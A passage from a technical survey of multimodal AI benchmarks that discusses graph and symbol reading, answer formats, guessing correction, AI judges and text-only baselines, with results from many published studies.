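GRAB tests exact reading directly. Roberts and colleagues generated most of its 3,284 questions with plotting software, so they knew the correct answers without having to annotate anything. The questions cover 23 properties of graphs, such as intercepts, correlations and the area under a curve, and fall into five tasks:

- *Properties* asks about one function or data series, for example the equation of a line.
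- *Functions* asks for an average over as many as ten functions in the same graph.
- *Series* does the same for data series.
- *Transforms* asks about a function after up to ten changes, such as reflections and rotations.
- *Real* has hand-drawn graphs, graphs inside screenshots and graphs with visual noise.

Among the 20 models, all from 2024 or earlier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 21.0%. It scored 41.8% on Properties, 15.5% on Functions, 11.0% on Series, 10.0% on Transforms and 19.6% on Real. The drop after Properties suggests the models had trouble keeping several curves apart or combining many readings. An average of ten readings is wrong if one reading is far enough off, so the low scores on these tasks don't necessarily mean the models misread most of the curves.

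GRAB also counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly, so "The answer is 5" was marked wrong if the expected answer was "5". This may explain why Reka Core, the largest model in its family, scored 1.5%, while the smaller Reka Flash scored 9.5%. Roberts and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that a model should follow instructions, but it means that GRAB's scores depend on both graph reading and following the answer format.

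GPT-4o scored 14.9% on GRAB, a benchmark of questions about graphs, and more than 60% on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about many kinds of image. Most MathVista questions are multiple choice, so the gap reflects the answer format as well as the difficulty of the graphs.

GRAB's scores are too old to show how well current models read graphs.

### Handwriting, emojis, circuits and molecules

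Li and colleagues tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on five kinds of symbol: handwritten Chinese characters, emojis, mathematical graphs and figures, physics diagrams and chemical structures. Their benchmark has more than 13,000 items in 38 tasks at three levels. At the first level, the model must recognise symbols; at the second, combine them; and at the third, find errors or interpret meaning that depends on context.

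Models often did worse at recognising symbols than at the supposedly harder tasks. GPT-4o scored 26.3 on identifying the elements of a geometric figure and 77.7 on checking whether a function's definition was valid. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 26.7 on identifying chemical bonds and 86.7 on predicting the products of a reaction.

Li and colleagues explain this pattern as compensation, in which a model uses its knowledge from text to make up for poor vision, and their examples make this plausible. One model, asked how many zeros a plotted function has, read the formula printed in the image and didn't use the curve. Another, asked to count the hydrogen atoms in a benzene ring with a nitro group attached, added up the usual formulas for the two parts and got six. The correct number is five, because the nitro group replaces one hydrogen.

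The numbers are weaker evidence than the examples because the tasks may have different chance levels. Judging whether a definition is valid may leave only a few possible answers, while listing the parts of a figure leaves many. If so, a model that guessed at random would also do better at judging definitions, the supposedly harder task.

Li and colleagues' human baseline partly addresses this problem. Five people with at least a master's degree answered 1,000 of the questions with the same prompts as the models. Their accuracy was highest on recognition, the first level, and lower by the third, so the models' difficulty with recognition isn't simply due to confusing questions. But we can't tell from the human scores how much of the models' success on the later levels came from guessing.

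Models also did better on some kinds of symbol than others. Most scored below 2 out of 100 at spotting handwritten characters that don't exist, because they tended to read the faulty character as a real one. GPT-4o scored 55.8 on English words spelled in emojis, but got 3.3% and 5.0% right on two tasks with Chinese idioms in emojis. Many of the idioms depend on words that sound alike, so a model can recognise every emoji and still get the idiom wrong.

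### WorldBench's seven domains

Of these three tests, *WorldBench* covers the widest range of pictures. Yin, Krishnakumar and colleagues (2026) listed 2,000 visual concepts, from crabs to online shopping carts, and then found one picture for each. They preferred cluttered scenes to close-ups of single objects. Each picture has one question with four options.

They measured the variety of the pictures by running 1,000 images from each benchmark through image encoders and checking how widely the results spread. If $p_i$ is the share of the variation that lies in direction $i$, the effective rank is

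$$\text{ER}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

The effective rank is 1 if all the variation lies in one direction and 10 if it is spread evenly over ten directions. WorldBench usually came first or second among the nine benchmarks compared. But the ranking depended on the encoder. On a related measure, MMBench came first with one encoder and fourth with another. For this reason, 12 volunteers were also asked to compare sets of pictures, and WorldBench came out as the most varied.

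The table shows three of the 15 models that Yin and colleagues tested. The picture descriptions are approximate.

| Domain | Mostly | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-VL-Plus, reasoning | GPT-5.4, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living things | Photographs | 62.0% | 56.3% | 55.5% |
| Objects | Photographs | 60.7% | 62.8% | 53.8% |
| Scenes | Photographs | 61.4% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| Digital world | Web pages and screenshots | 71.4% | 58.9% | 67.3% |
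| Academics | Diagrams | 64.0% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| Documents, charts and tables | Text and charts | 73.8% | 60.2% | 64.5% |
| Agents | Robot cameras, games and websites | 62.0% | 63.3% | 63.9% |
| Overall | | 64.0% | 59.3% | 58.2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall score of the 15 models, on a test where guessing would score 25%. It did better on charts and documents than on photographs, but this doesn't mean that charts are easier to read, because the question writers set the difficulty of every domain by revising each question until at least one leading model got it wrong. This procedure also puts the models used for checking, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, at a disadvantage, since every question is one that at least one of them failed. Comparisons between models are more reliable than comparisons between domains, but they aren't entirely fair either.

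### Whether skill carries over between image types

There is good evidence that models that do well on one kind of picture tend to do well on others. Yin and colleagues compared model scores on WorldBench with scores on MMMU and two other varied benchmarks, and found an average correlation of 0.94, where 1 means that scores rise and fall together perfectly. They present this as a sign that WorldBench measures something different, since its average was the lowest of the four benchmarks, but 0.94 is still very high. Li and colleagues found that models strong on mathematical symbols were usually strong on physics and chemistry too.

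Part of this agreement comes from comparing strong models with weak ones. Yin and colleagues calculated the correlation only for models they ran themselves, whose overall scores range from 34.6% to 56.6% in their main table. A larger, better-trained model will usually beat a small one on any kind of picture, so a high correlation is almost guaranteed.

Across all 15 models scored on WorldBench, accuracy on objects correlates at about 0.87 with accuracy on documents, charts and tables. Without the three weakest models, the correlation falls to about 0.66, so among the stronger models, accuracy on photographs of objects only moderately predicts accuracy on charts.

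The overall scores of GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-VL-Plus are only 1.1 points apart, but Qwen led by 9.0 points on objects and GPT-5.4 led by 8.4 points on the digital world. The exact gaps are uncertain because the 2,000 questions are spread over seven domains, and chance can move a domain score by five or six points. Still, the score for screenshots is more useful than the overall score for choosing a model to read screenshots.

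A correlation also can't show whether learning to read one kind of picture helps with another, because the best models have usually trained on more of everything. A better test would be to train a model on one image type and evaluate it on another. Icon645 comes close to this, and its encoder trained on photographs lost only a point or two on icons. Shen and colleagues' CLIP models gained an average of 1.2 points on VQA's photographs after training on school exercises, which suggests that the benefit in the other direction is small.

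Specialised programs can fail even on new pictures of the type they were built for. Wang and colleagues tested Inter-GPS's figure reader on a new set of plane-geometry figures, some of them handwritten. It scored 20.6 out of 100 overall, while their own model scored 96.4. Inter-GPS's reader found 90.0% of the points, 52.8% of the lines and 7.7% of the circles, but only 3.6% of the lines it reported were correct. Some of the difference may come from converting its output into a new notation, but a gap this large suggests that it had learned the style of two textbooks rather than how to read geometric figures in general.

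## Question formats and scoring

Answer format can affect a score as much as the kind of picture does. On Geometry3K, InternVL3-78B scored 17 points lower when it had to produce the answer instead of choosing among four options. Benchmarks use three main formats. In multiple choice, which includes yes-or-no questions, the solver picks from a list of texts or pictures. In a fill-in, the solver supplies a word or a number. In a free-text question, the solver writes its own answer, and a person or a program judges whether it is right.

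Some benchmarks mix question formats. MDK12-Bench, by Zhou and colleagues, has five, including one in which several options can be correct. With four options, there are $2^4-1=15$ possible selections, so a random selection is right about 6.7% of the time, compared with 25% on a single-answer question.

### Free answers in VQA

People often give different answers to the same question about a photograph. Agrawal and colleagues therefore collected ten answers per question and gave a model credit according to how many people agreed with it:

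$$\text{credit}=\min\left(\frac{\text{number of people who gave that answer}}{3},\,1\right).$$

Suppose six people say a wall is "white", three say "tan" and one says "off-white". A model that answers "white" or "tan" gets full credit, one that answers "off-white" gets a third, and one that answers "cream" gets none because nobody gave that answer.

The published scores include one more step. A person's answer can be compared only with those of the other nine people, so to treat models the same way, the team left out one annotator at a time and averaged the ten results. For "tan", seven of the ten panels still contain all three matching answers and three panels contain only two:

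$$\frac{7\times 1+3\times\frac{2}{3}}{10}=0.9.$$

By the same method, "off-white" earns 0.3 and "white" still earns 1.

Before comparing answers, VQA's scoring program converts them to lower case, turns number words into digits, and removes punctuation and articles. It doesn't match synonyms or plurals, so "happy" and "joyful" count as different answers. Agrawal and colleagues rejected software that compares meanings because it tends to treat words such as "left" and "right" as similar. Exact matching suits VQA fairly well, since 89.32% of the answers to questions about photographs are a single word.

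People scored 83.30% on the photographs under this rule. They scored 95.77% on yes-or-no questions but 72.67% on questions that need an answer other than yes, no or a number, partly because the matching is strict. A model that always gave the most common human answer would therefore beat the human score.

VQA also has a multiple-choice version with 18 options per question. The options include the most common human answer, three plausible answers from people who had not seen the image, and the ten most popular answers in the dataset, such as "yes", "2" and "white". The rest are correct answers to other questions.

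The best model in the original paper scored 58.16% on the free-answer version and 63.09% on the multiple-choice one. On a separate test split, giving the model answer options raised its score on questions that needed words other than yes or no from 43.08% to 53.01%, but left its yes-or-no score almost unchanged (80.50% and 80.52%).

Always answering "yes" scored 29.66% in both versions. Picking one of 18 options at random would score far lower, so random guessing can be too weak a baseline when some answers are much more common than others.

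### IconQA's three tasks

Lu and colleagues report IconQA's three tasks separately. The solver chooses among pictures in 57,672 questions, chooses among short texts in 31,578, and fills in a blank in 18,189. The fill-in answers are short numbers, and the scoring program accepts either digits or words, such as "4" or "four".

| Solver | Choice among images | Choice among texts | Fill-in |
|---|---|---|---|
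| Random guessing | 41.70% | 50.07% | 0.29% |
| Patch-TRM | 82.66% | 75.19% | 83.62% |
| People | 95.69% | 93.91% | 93.56% |

Patch-TRM scored higher on fill-in questions than on other formats, even though guessing rarely helps on fill-ins. Open-answer questions are therefore not always harder for a model, at least when the answer is a small number and the model has trained on more than 10,000 similar questions.

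The 50.07% for guessing among text choices looks too high. Lu and colleagues say these questions have two to five options, so guessing could reach 50% only if nearly all of them had two. Two models, one given only the question and the other only the picture, scored about 36% on this task, which is closer to what guessing would give with a mix of two to five options.

### Correcting for guessing

When the number of options varies between questions, the average number of options isn't enough to work out the chance level. Shen and colleagues report an average of 2.8 options for the STEM dataset's science questions, which would give a chance level of 35.7% (1 ÷ 2.8), but random guessing scored 38.6%. Questions with few options raise the chance level more than questions with many options lower it. For example, if half of a test's questions have two options and half have four, the average is three,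 but the chance level is (50% + 25%) ÷ 2 = 37.5%, not 33.3%.

A simple correction makes scores from tests with different chance levels, such as 39.83% on ScienceQA and an average of 36.9% on the STEM dataset, easier to compare. It uses the formula for Inter-GPS's guesses on Geometry3K, with any chance level $c$ in place of the 1/4, so that accuracy is $A=s+(1-s)c$, where $s$ is the share of questions solved. Solving for $s$ gives

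$$s=\frac{A-c}{1-c}.$$

The best GPT-3 result in the ScienceQA paper, by Lu and colleagues, was 75.17%, which becomes

$$\frac{0.7517-0.3983}{1-0.3983}\approx 0.587,$$

or about 59%. The human score falls less, from 88.40% to about 81%, so the gap between people and GPT-3 grows from 13 points to 22.

The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random among all the options. A model that could always rule out two of four options and guessed between the other two would score 50% on average. The formula would correct this to 33%, even though the model had not fully worked out any answer. A corrected score is therefore best read as a rough upper estimate of the share of questions the model solved.

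### What the options give away

Eliminating options often takes less knowledge than solving the problem. In the Geometry3K problem with a side of length 32 and a 54° angle, the options were 18.8, 23.2, 25.9 and 44.0. The unknown length is one of the shorter sides of a right triangle whose longest side is 32, so it can't be 44.0. It is opposite the larger of the two acute angles, so it must be longer than 32 ÷ √2 ≈ 22.6, which rules out 18.8. Guessing between the remaining two options gives an even chance of choosing the correct answer, 25.9, without using sines.

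A solver can also work backwards from the options. If a question asks for a positive number $x$ such that $x^2+x=56$, and the options are 5, 6, 7 and 8, the solver can try each one and find that $7^2+7=56$. This requires multiplication and addition, but not knowing how to solve a quadratic equation.

The wording of the options can be enough to answer a multiple-choice question. One MMMU question asks for the five stages of a virus infecting a bacterium, as labelled in a figure. Llama 3 70B, a text-only model from Meta, correctly chose the option that listed the stages in their usual biological order. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, tested simple rules that used only the wording of the questions and options, without a model. The rules scored between 2.9 and 9.7 points above chance on six benchmarks of questions about videos.

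The position of the correct option affects scores most when the options are badly arranged. In a 2026 benchmark of 3D reasoning, models were asked how many blocks an object contained, first as an open question and then with five options. The options raised accuracy by an average of 39.0 points across twelve open models. But the correct number was always the third option, and one model scored 100% without seeing any images by choosing the third option every time. The 39-point gain therefore combines the benefit of having options with the effect of a fixed position. A fair comparison would need shuffled options.

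Most benchmarks routinely shuffle the answer options, and strong models now seem to have little preference for any position. When Piercy and colleagues changed the order of the options or replaced the letters with digits, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash changed by at most 1.3 points on any of the six benchmarks.

Weaker models can be much more sensitive to how the options look. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) combined four kinds of label (such as A or 1), four ways of punctuating the label and three ways of separating the options to make 48 versions of each prompt, all with the same meaning. They tested seven open models on five datasets and rotated the options to cancel out any preference for a position. On one dataset, changing the labels and punctuation moved LLaVA-OneVision from second-lowest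 to first and changed its accuracy by almost 50 points.

Part of the cause is how models split text into pieces called tokens. Some models turn an opening bracket and the letter after it into a single token, so the letter the model is supposed to return never appears as its own token in the input. LLaVA-1.5 scored an average of 43.4 points lower on such prompts, while Gemma 3, which always keeps the letter separate, did not have this problem. MMMU and MMMU-Pro both put the letter in brackets.

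The effect was smaller in newer commercial models but didn't disappear. GPT-5.2-mini scored between 67.6% and 71.8% on one of the datasets, depending on the format, so a four-point difference between two models can come from punctuation.

### Ten options instead of four

Adding wrong options makes guessing and elimination less useful. For *MMMU-Pro*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) removed the MMMU questions that text-only models could answer and drew 1,800 of the rest. GPT-4o then suggested new wrong options, Claude 3.5 filtered them, and human experts reviewed the results in two rounds. The experts dropped 70 questions, and most of the remaining 1,730 have ten options.

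The team tested each model on the same questions both with the original options and with the longer list. The scores in the last two columns are corrected for guessing.

| Model | Four options | Ten options | Four, corrected | Ten, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 24.9% | 12.8% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 54.0% | 53.0% | 47.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7% | 55.0% | 51.7% | 48.4% |
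| GPT-4o mini | 55.3% | 39.9% | 40.5% | 31.1% |

If GPT-4o had known 53.0% of the answers and guessed evenly on the rest, the longer list of options would have lowered its score to about 59%. Its score fell to 54.0%, so less successful guessing explains only about half of the 10.7-point drop. The correction doesn't account for the other half, which probably came from GPT-4o eliminating some of the original wrong options or choosing some of the new ones because they seemed plausible.

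The new options also changed the order of the two leading models. GPT-4o was one point ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with four options and one point behind with ten.

Adding options could also make a question unfair, for example if one of the new options is a defensible answer. A new test on people would have helped to check this, but Yue and colleagues judged it too expensive and estimated human scores from the original MMMU answers. They assumed that people who had written out a solution would not be distracted by new options, and estimated scores of 73.0% to 85.4% with ten options.

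MMMU-Pro also has a version in which the question and options are part of a screenshot or photo, so the model receives no separate text. On this version, GPT-4o's score fell by another 4.3 points, to 49.7%, and LLaVA-OneVision-72B's fell by 14.0 points. The final MMMU-Pro score is the average of a model's scores on the two ten-option versions.

### Removing the question

The answer options can also reveal what the question is. Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Jako Tako or Fluent?* on PoVisLE, a benchmark with 1,117 images and 2,366 questions about Polish culture and language, of which 855 are multiple-choice, 868 yes-or-no and 643 open.

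PoVisLE's multiple-choice scoring is unusually strict. The team asks each question once for every rotation of the options (ABC, BCA and CAB, for example) and counts it as correct only if the model chooses the right answer every time. With four options, random guessing has a $(1/4)^4$ chance of success, or about 0.4%, close to the paper's random baseline of 0.38%.

Kołos and colleagues then removed the question but kept the image and the answer options. They tested four models, running two of them both with and without extended reasoning. The table shows accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

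| Model | With the question | Without the question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, reasoning | 65.94% | 55.99% |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning | 64.07% | 51.79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.52% | 47.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.28% | 53.03% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 56.45% | 39.50% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 45.26% | 39.97% |

When they were not given the question, the models kept 70% to 88% of their multiple-choice scores. They all scored 0% on open questions and stayed close to 50% on yes-or-no questions.

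The models may still have used the picture to get these results. If an item shows a church and lists four churches, the question is fairly obvious, but a model still has to recognise the building. A model that answers this way has only shown that it can match a picture to a name, and the more interesting part of some questions, such as a point of history or grammar, may add little to the score. While writing the dataset, Kołos and colleagues revised questions that models often answered from the image and options alone, so other benchmarks may well contain more of them.

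Open answers don't always stop a model from guessing without the question. In the IconQA paper, a model trained on the pictures without the questions got 46.65% of the fill-in-the-blank questions right, and 64.02% of the questions tagged as measurement. Presumably a drawing of an object beside a ruler has only one likely question. PoVisLE's open questions are much more varied, and the models weren't trained on them.

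### The same questions with and without options

To compare the two formats, Piercy and colleagues gave Gemini 3.6 Flash the questions from six video benchmarks, once with the options and once without. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each open answer from 0 to 100 against the reference answer. A rating of 80 or more counts as correct in the table. For the last column, another model chose the option closest to the open answer, without seeing the video.

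| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open, Anthropic judge | Open, OpenAI judge | Open answer matched to an option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 86.7% | 63.2% | 54.0% | 77.1% |
| EgoSchema | 80.6% | 22.6% | 30.2% | 73.9% |
| LVBench | 84.1% | 63.8% | 56.0% | 67.7% |
| QBench-Video | 74.7% | 64.2% | 60.3% | 66.2% |
| Perception Test | 82.6% | 65.6% | 64.5% | 69.8% |
| Video-MME v2 | 68.2% | 43.6% | 38.0% | 49.3% |

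Multiple choice gave the highest score on every benchmark, but for different reasons. On EgoSchema, the model's open answers were usually close enough to the right option for the matching model to find it, yet the judges rejected most of them. Much of the gap between multiple-choice and open-answer scores therefore comes from strict grading. On LVBench and Video-MME v2, matching closed little of the gap, so the options must have helped the model find answers it didn't reach by itself. The matching scores are somewhat generous, because a vague answer can still be closer to the right option than to the others.

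Piercy and colleagues tested when the options help, using three AI agents that search a video in several steps. The agents worked through each question without the options and saw them only when it was time to answer. Their scores were within 3.4 points of their ordinary multiple-choice scores in all 18 combinations of agent and benchmark. The options therefore seem to help mainly with the final choice, not with the search for evidence. Withholding the options until the end is a practical way to reuse an existing multiple-choice benchmark, although the agent can still eliminate options at the last step.

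Score differences between multiple-choice and open questions would matter less if both formats ranked models in the same order. Rosenthal and colleagues compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of models is in the same order and close to 0 if about half of the pairs are reversed. Tau was 0.67 on one dataset, 0.52 on another and 0.09 on a third. With seven models there are 21 pairs, so a tau of 0.52 corresponds to 16 pairs in the same order and 5 reversed. On the dataset with a tau of 0.09, the multiple-choice ranking was almost no guide to the open one. However, seven models are a small sample, and the open answers were graded by an AI judge that the team had not systematically checked.

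### Grading open answers

The simplest way to grade an open answer is to compare it with the reference letter by letter, but this can reject correct answers. PoVisLE requires correct Polish spelling and capitalisation, so it accepts "powstanie warszawskie", the Warsaw Uprising, but rejects the same words with capital letters. Such strictness is reasonable in a test of Polish but would be a flaw in a test of history. Kołos and colleagues reduced the problem by stating the expected form in each prompt and accepting several variants for some questions.

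Multiple choice has matching errors too. QBench-Video's official scoring program accepts only a bare letter, but in a run without the video, Gemini 3.6 Flash put the letter in brackets in 562 of its 868 answers. The official program scored the run at 17.3%, while a more flexible program scored the same answers at 50.8%. The official score was below the 37.3% chance level, which is a good sign that something is wrong with the scoring.

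An AI judge can accept different wordings, but the score then depends on the judge. Piercy and colleagues ran their scoring three times, and the results barely changed, with a median standard deviation of 0.03 points and a maximum of 0.65. But switching between the OpenAI and Anthropic judges changed the accuracy for the same answers by up to 11.9 points. The Anthropic judge gave Gemini higher scores on five of the benchmarks and the OpenAI judge did so on EgoSchema, so neither was consistently more lenient. Repeating a run with the same judge is therefore a poor test of whether its verdicts are right.

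*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) reports better agreement. Its two judges gave the same verdict on 96.6% of 32,640 open answers, so their overall scores can differ by at most 3.4 points. However, both judges were small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini, and may share the same mistakes. They also marked answers only as correct or incorrect, which leaves less room for disagreement than a scale with a cut-off at 80. On the same benchmark, multiple choice raised accuracy by 25 to 60 points over open answers, a gap too large for the judges' disagreements to explain.

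Judges may also share the weaknesses of the models they grade. Kołos and colleagues avoided AI judges for PoVisLE because a model that knows little about Polish culture can't reliably mark answers about it. MDK12-Bench uses GPT-4o to extract the final answer from each response and a GPT model to award partial credit, and GPT-4o is also one of the models tested.

MDK12-Bench gives partial credit by fixed rules. An exact match earns 1, and one correct blank out of two earns 0.5. This is more informative than all-or-nothing marking, but it still assesses only the final answer.

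Grading a model's working as well as its answer can show whether it reached a correct answer for the right reasons. Lu and colleagues did something similar for ScienceQA, asking people to check the explanations that models wrote with their answers. People rated 65.2% of GPT-3's explanations as relevant, correct and complete, compared with 56.9% for UnifiedQA, a smaller model trained on ScienceQA's explanations. Automatic measures of similarity to the reference text ranked the models in the opposite order, with 0.811 for UnifiedQA and 0.595 for GPT-3. UnifiedQA had probably learned the style of the reference explanations, which raises similarity scores whether or not the reasoning is sound.

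GPT-3 also wrote its explanation after its answer, so the explanation may not show how it reached the answer. When Lu and colleagues asked for the lecture or explanation first, accuracy on 1,000 questions fell from 73.6% to between 51.5% and 60.6%, mainly because the model often stopped or reached its length limit before answering.

### Choosing a format

The advantages of multiple choice are mostly practical. A program can mark thousands of answers at almost no cost, two teams that use the same prompt and program get the same marks for the same answers, and nobody has to decide whether a synonym counts as correct. Kołos and colleagues consider open questions the most informative kind, yet about 73% of PoVisLE is multiple choice or yes-or-no because those formats are easier to mark reliably.

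The case against multiple choice is that users rarely list possible answers when they ask a model about a picture. Multiple-choice scores overstate how well a model would do without the options, by 10 to 58 points in the comparison by Piercy and colleagues. The format also can't test some tasks, such as writing a long document or a program.

Short answers with one correct form, such as IconQA's fill-ins and CLEVR's one-word answers, leave little room for guessing and need no judge. They work well for numbers, colours and names, but most "why" questions don't have a single short answer.

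For existing multiple-choice benchmarks, the remedies partly offset the format's efficiency. Rotating the options as in PoVisLE takes one run per option, which is about four runs per question in that benchmark (4.29 options on average) and ten for a ten-option question. Trying all 48 prompt formats in the study by Rosenthal and colleagues takes 48 times as many runs. Reporting the chance level and the exact prompt takes no extra runs, and making a scoring program accept a letter in brackets takes very little work.

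## Whether the questions need the image

A text-only test removes the images from a benchmark and leaves everything else unchanged. If a model still gets a question right, either the text was enough or the model guessed correctly. The text can be enough because the wording or the options reveal the answer, because the model already knows the fact, or because the question and its answer were in its training data. A text-only score doesn't show which of these causes was responsible.

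The score also means little without the chance level. Suppose a model scores 80% on a four-option benchmark and 50% without the images. It has kept 50/80, or 63%, of its accuracy, but guessing alone would have earned half of those 50 points. A fairer measure is the share of the model's lead over guessing that survives. With $A_{\text{image}}$ and $A_{\text{text}}$ for accuracy with and without images and $c$ for the chance level, it is

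$$r=\frac{A_{\text{text}}-c}{A_{\text{image}}-c}=\frac{50-25}{80-25}\approx 45\%.$$

### VQA's common answers

Agrawal and colleagues told VQA's question writers to ask only questions that need the picture. "What is the mustache made of?" needs it, because anyone relying on common sense would say hair. They also collected about 1.8 million answers from people who hadn't seen the photographs, to use as wrong options in the multiple-choice version.

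These precautions couldn't change how common some answers were. Always answering "yes" scored about half as high as the best model in the original paper, and a trained model can do better by learning the usual answer to each kind of question. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Goyal and colleagues showed in 2017 that models trained on VQA could answer correctly from the question text alone.

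VQA v2 addressed this by pairing a question with two similar photographs that lead to different answers. For example, "Is the man wearing a hat?" might go with one photograph of a man in a hat and one of a bareheaded man. A model that sees only the question must give the same answer both times, so it gets at most one of the two right. If "yes" had been correct for 80% of such questions in the original VQA dataset, always answering "yes" would have scored 80% there but only 50% on the pairs.

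Pairing a question with two pictures that give different answers works better for everyday photographs than for school material. Photographs of men with and without hats are easy to find, but a question about a particular textbook diagram may have no natural second picture.

### ScienceQA without its images

In ScienceQA, 48.7% of the questions have an image, so a text-only test changes nothing for the rest. Lu and colleagues trained versions of one model, Top-Down, on different parts of the input. The last column of the table covers only the questions with an image.

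| Solver and input | All questions | Questions with an image |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 39.83% | 40.08% |
| Top-Down, question without its options | 39.85% | 35.15% |
| Top-Down, question and options | 54.44% | 50.37% |
| Top-Down, question, options and image | 58.26% | 54.49% |
| GPT-3, with captions instead of images | 75.17% | 67.43% |
| People | 88.40% | 87.50% |

The version of the model that scored 39.85% never saw the answer options, so it could learn little except which of A, B and C was right most often. Lu and colleagues nevertheless took its score as a sign that the dataset is robust. On the questions that have an image, the model scored about 10 points above guessing when given the options but not the image, and about 14 points above when given both, so 71% of its lead over guessing didn't depend on the image.

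Top-Down was a weak model, and it may have gained little from the images because it interpreted diagrams poorly. GPT-3's result is better evidence. It scored 75.17%, compared with 61.87% for the best model trained with the images. Much of that score comes from questions without an image, where GPT-3 got about 80% right. On questions with an image it scored 67.43%, which was 5 points above the best model given the images but 20 points below people. The captions gave GPT-3 some visual information, so this isn't a strict text-only test.

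### The three filters of MMGist

Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, checked 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks, including AI2D, MMMU and MMMU-Pro, and kept 7,262 of them, partly to reduce computing time. Running one open model, Qwen3.5-27B, through all 18 benchmarks once takes 775 hours of GPU time.

| Filter | A question is removed if | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only | Five models average above 50% without the image (above 80% for yes-or-no questions) | 9,465 | 13,785 |
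| Saturation | Twelve models average above 90% with the image | 4,954 | 8,831 |
| Faulty questions | AI judges and human experts confirm a fault | 1,569 | 7,262 |

For the text-only filter, five smaller models from different companies answered each question eight times without its image. They averaged 66.7% on AI2D, their highest score on any of the 18 benchmarks, and 51.2% on MMMU. Random guessing scores about 24% on MMMU. After correcting for that, the models could answer roughly a third of its questions from the text.

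The thresholds rule out some lucky guesses, but not all. Suppose each of the five models picks one of a question's four options at random and repeats it all eight times. Three or more models would then choose the right option about 10% of the time, and the filter would remove the question even though its text gave no clue to the answer. That is close to a worst case, and the filter removed 40.7% of the questions, so luck can't explain most of the removals.

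The second filter removes saturated questions, which nearly all models answer correctly. Twelve models answered each remaining question eight times with the image. At the 90% threshold, a question still counts as saturated if one model fails all eight times, but not if two do. CountBench, a test of counting objects in pictures, lost 74.1% of its remaining questions this way, although studies from the year before had found that models struggled to count to ten. ZeroBench, which was designed to be very hard, lost none.

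About 11,560 questions, or 49.7% of the whole pool, were saturated. The saturation filter removed only 4,954 of these, so the text-only filter must already have removed about 6,600, which is 70% of its total removals. Most questions that models can answer without the image are also ones that almost every model gets right with it.

The last filter looks for questions that are hard only because the answer key is wrong, the question is ambiguous, or the scoring program fails to recognise a correct answer. Simple rules flagged 5,477 suspicious questions, for example those that every model failed or those where most answers agreed with each other but not with the key. Five AI models judged each flagged question, then judged it again after seeing each other's verdicts. Human experts reviewed every question that at least three of the models considered faulty. Of the 695 questions in the original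 pool that no model answered correctly, 27.8% were faulty, so most of them seem to be genuinely hard.

### Assuming an image or guessing

A text-only score also depends on what the model is told about the missing image. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, compared two versions of the test. In "mirage mode", the model receives the usual prompt, which mentions an image, without the image. In "guess mode", the prompt adds that the image has been removed and asks for a best guess. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored lower in guess mode on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, it did better in mirage mode in 23 of the 30 subjects and better in guess mode in 5.

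Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model which assumes an image is present also picks up hidden patterns in the questions. They inferred this and did not observe it directly, and their comparison covers one model. Even so, benchmark builders often screen out questions that don't need the image by telling a model to guess, and that method probably misses some questions the model could answer from the text.

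The team wrote 200 questions about images that didn't exist, and on average every model they tested described the missing image with confidence more than 60% of the time. When the prompt also included an instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate was 90% to 100% for most models. Asked for a licence plate number, Gemini 3 Pro gave "BYR 3342" and described the plate as being from Texas. Asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

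Asadi and colleagues use a "mirage score", which is accuracy in mirage mode, without the images, divided by accuracy with them. Four models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average across six benchmarks, with scores on individual benchmarks ranging from 60% to 99%. The ratio doesn't correct for chance. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A model that scored 70% with the scans and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of about 71%.

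The paper also gives how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images on three of the benchmarks. The table converts these counts to percentages and gives accuracy with images after the slash. MedXpertQA-MM covers medicine and MicroVQA covers microscopy.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 47.9% / 76.0% | 49.6% / 68.0% | 44.6% / 81.0% |
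| MedXpertQA-MM | 43.9% / 65.5% | 49.2% / 65.9% | 37.9% / 77.8% |
| MicroVQA | 43.8% / 61.5% | 44.9% / 63.5% | 32.1% / 68.8% |

Asadi and colleagues write that in every combination of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them. In these figures, Gemini 3 Pro is an exception on MicroVQA, where it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. The nine ratios average about 63%, below the reported 70–80%, though the counts may come from a separate run.

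MedXpertQA-MM questions have five options, so guessing scores 20%. GPT-5.1 kept 67% of its accuracy on these questions but only 52% of its lead over guessing, and Gemini 3 Pro kept 49% of its accuracy but only 31% of its lead.

Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of the three models on every benchmark when given the images and lowest without them, so its lead can't have come from answering better without images.

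The MMMU-Pro figures also show how quickly a text-only filter goes out of date. Yue and colleagues applied one to the benchmark in 2024, yet these three models answered 45–50% of the questions correctly without images. Guessing would get 12.8% right on the ten-option version, or about 25% if the questions had four options, as Asadi and colleagues describe them. Newer models know more, and the questions have been public long enough to be in their training data.

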